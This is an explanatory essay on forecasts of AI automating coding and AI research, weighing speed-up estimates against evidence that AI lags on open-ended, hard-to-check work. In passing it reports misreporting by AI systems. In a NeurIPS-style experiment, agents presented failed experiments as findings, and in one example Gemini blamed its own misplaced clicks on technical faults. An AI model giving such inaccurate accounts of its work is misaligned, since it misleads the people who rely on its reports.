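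METR then found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they say is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters had lowered their estimates of this early speed-up in December, and they turned out to have been too pessimistic about it.

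### From coding to research judgement

Lifland and colleagues define full automation of coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher arrives, roughly, when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. An AI could meet the coding definition and still be worse than people at some programming tasks, if its speed made up for those weaknesses. Speed helps less in research if choosing which experiments to run is a bottleneck. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and many see it as the main thing holding AI back, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

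The simplest of the August calculations for coding leaves out taste. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected this gain to double every five months, and thought full automation would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.

months to full automation = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

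Research taste matters at the next stage. For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many settings and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by that month. In the middle of the remaining range, AI already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026, and a superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027 instead.

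The forecasters infer AI's taste from the speed-up instead of measuring it directly. METR's estimate is weak evidence of how well AI chooses experiments, because it covers progress on well-specified tasks and, according to Kwa's formulas, extra code alone could produce a speed-up of about that size.

The other methods have the same problem. One extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research that Claude does at each level of automation, and gives late 2027 for a superhuman researcher. But a company hands over the easiest work first, so the last tasks may take longer than the trend suggests. Another extrapolates employees' reports of their own productivity, and gives mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from a single company, which makes their rough agreement less reassuring. In August, the forecasters were also somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for automated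 coding, but they revised their outlook sharply three months later.

The forecast also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, AI contributed a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. If AI accounts for less than half, as Tadepalli argues, its speedup falls below about 1.4 times, and much of the surprise that drove the forecast disappears.

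thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Mother Jones reports that even among people who worry most about AI, the usual view is that the extreme risks are a few years away. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But thezvi also quotes its warning that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, so it isn't confident. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

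### Reasons to expect the gaps to close

AI is improving in its weak areas too, including abstract puzzles and the design of evaluations. It is also becoming capable of messy practical jobs. In an experiment described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. A human intervened once, after the agent forgot where certain credentials were stored, and the experimenters considered this intervention avoidable.

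A more ambitious argument is that any remaining gap is temporary, because once AI can do AI research, it can work on whatever it is still bad at. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, describes this view in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, although she doubts it.

How far AI can fix its own weaknesses depends on why they exist. If AI reads clocks badly because no company has bothered to build the training data, AI engineers can fix that at little cost, and could do the same for many other neglected skills. But if it takes years to tell a good answer from a bad one, adding engineers doesn't supply the missing feedback. Research taste is partly this kind of problem, and AI would need it to do the research that is supposed to fix the other weaknesses.

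### Reasons to expect them to last

Toner expects AI to keep getting better and to keep being bad at important things along the way. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal before then. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The temperature will even out in the end, but for a long time there are swirls of hot and cold, and a molecule in one of them is surrounded by fluid hotter or colder than the average.

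Besides the difficulty of checking answers, Toner gives several reasons for lasting gaps. One is that some workplaces are hard to describe to an AI. A programmer can paste code straight into a model, but a colleague of hers who manages research grants has to deal with several awkward online systems, out-of-date guidance, and the question of whom to phone for an exception. Another is that in some fields people will try to trick the AI. A military user has an enemy with every reason to do so, while a scientist using AI for research does not. Work that seems purely mental can also depend on physical experience, as when a senior chemist who has spent decades building equipment by hand advises a younger one over a video call.

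Her examples of weakness are dated. In one, Google's Gemini, selling T-shirts online, reported a series of technical faults that were mostly its own misplaced clicks. In another, Claude, running a small shop at Anthropic, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Mollick's trials suggest that simple mistakes like these are no longer the main problem. Her reasons hold up better, since better models don't make a university's grant rules any easier to write down.

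Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They think forecasts like AI 2027 are misleading because most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and web access to answer each question, but it could not look up the researchers' answer. The researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the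 agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

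Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. However, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also had no human baseline. Many other competent researchers might have produced a poor paper too if given the same question and six days. Bommasani, Narayanan and Toner co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for their views, though staff of the UK's AI Security Institute also took part.

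The experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing, because two projects from one summer can't establish a trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some evidence on growth. It estimated in 2026 that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times. At four months per doubling, that is a lead of about 17 months instead of eight. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's, and that gap did not seem to be growing quickly. So the easiest work to check has pulled away faster than expected, which fits a growing gap, but ordinary work has roughly kept pace with METR's tasks, which doesn't.

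### What would settle the question

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, interviewed experts about what still separates current systems from AI that could automate most cognitive work. Its report lists eight limitations. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six of them, with signs of progress to look for. The table's last column shows where things stood in late 2026, well after the interviews.

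| Limitation | Sign of progress | Evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that is hard to check | Winning contests with human judges, such as essay prizes | Near METR's bar at designing evaluations, below people at judging philosophical arguments |
| Work that takes people a long time | Longer time horizons, in software and beyond | Up to 27 hours on checkable tasks |
| Messy environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a shop | An app published with one human intervention |
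| Reliability | Fewer invented facts, and success on long chains of reasoning | Little change in the estimated 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks |
| Adapting to a job | Models that go on learning after release, outside the laboratory | Agents that still lose track of instructions and credentials |
| Original insight | AI hypotheses that hold up more often, and papers in top journals | Major proofs in mathematics, but two rejected papers in AI research |

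AI has improved fastest on long tasks. Extrapolating the trend at the time, AISI projected month-long software tasks by 2030. At METR's November pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, in under ten months.

Acceptance at a leading venue is weaker evidence of AI's research ability than it seems. In 2025, a paper generated by an AI system called Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a major language-technology conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

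Researchers could measure how long AI takes to go from matching a competent professional on a checkable task, such as making a given experiment run, to matching one on a related open-ended task, such as deciding which experiment to run. This delay is a better measure of whether the weak areas are catching up than any single success. If it stays at, say, two years, the weak areas are catching up on a fixed schedule, and forecasters can add two years to their dates for checkable tasks. A lengthening delay would support Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. If AI research were starting to repair AI's weaknesses, we would expect the delay to shrink.

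Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. The gap is closing if the original authors start accepting the results, but not if the engineering keeps improving while the agents still can't abandon a bad idea. Either result would be much more convincing if human researchers got the same questions and time limit, and the graders didn't know who wrote what.

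The AI Futures Project's forecast can be tested sooner. It assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. If that holds, and coding is fully automated by the end of 2027 while companies still depend on people to choose their experiments, the forecast will have been wrong about the step from coding to judgement.
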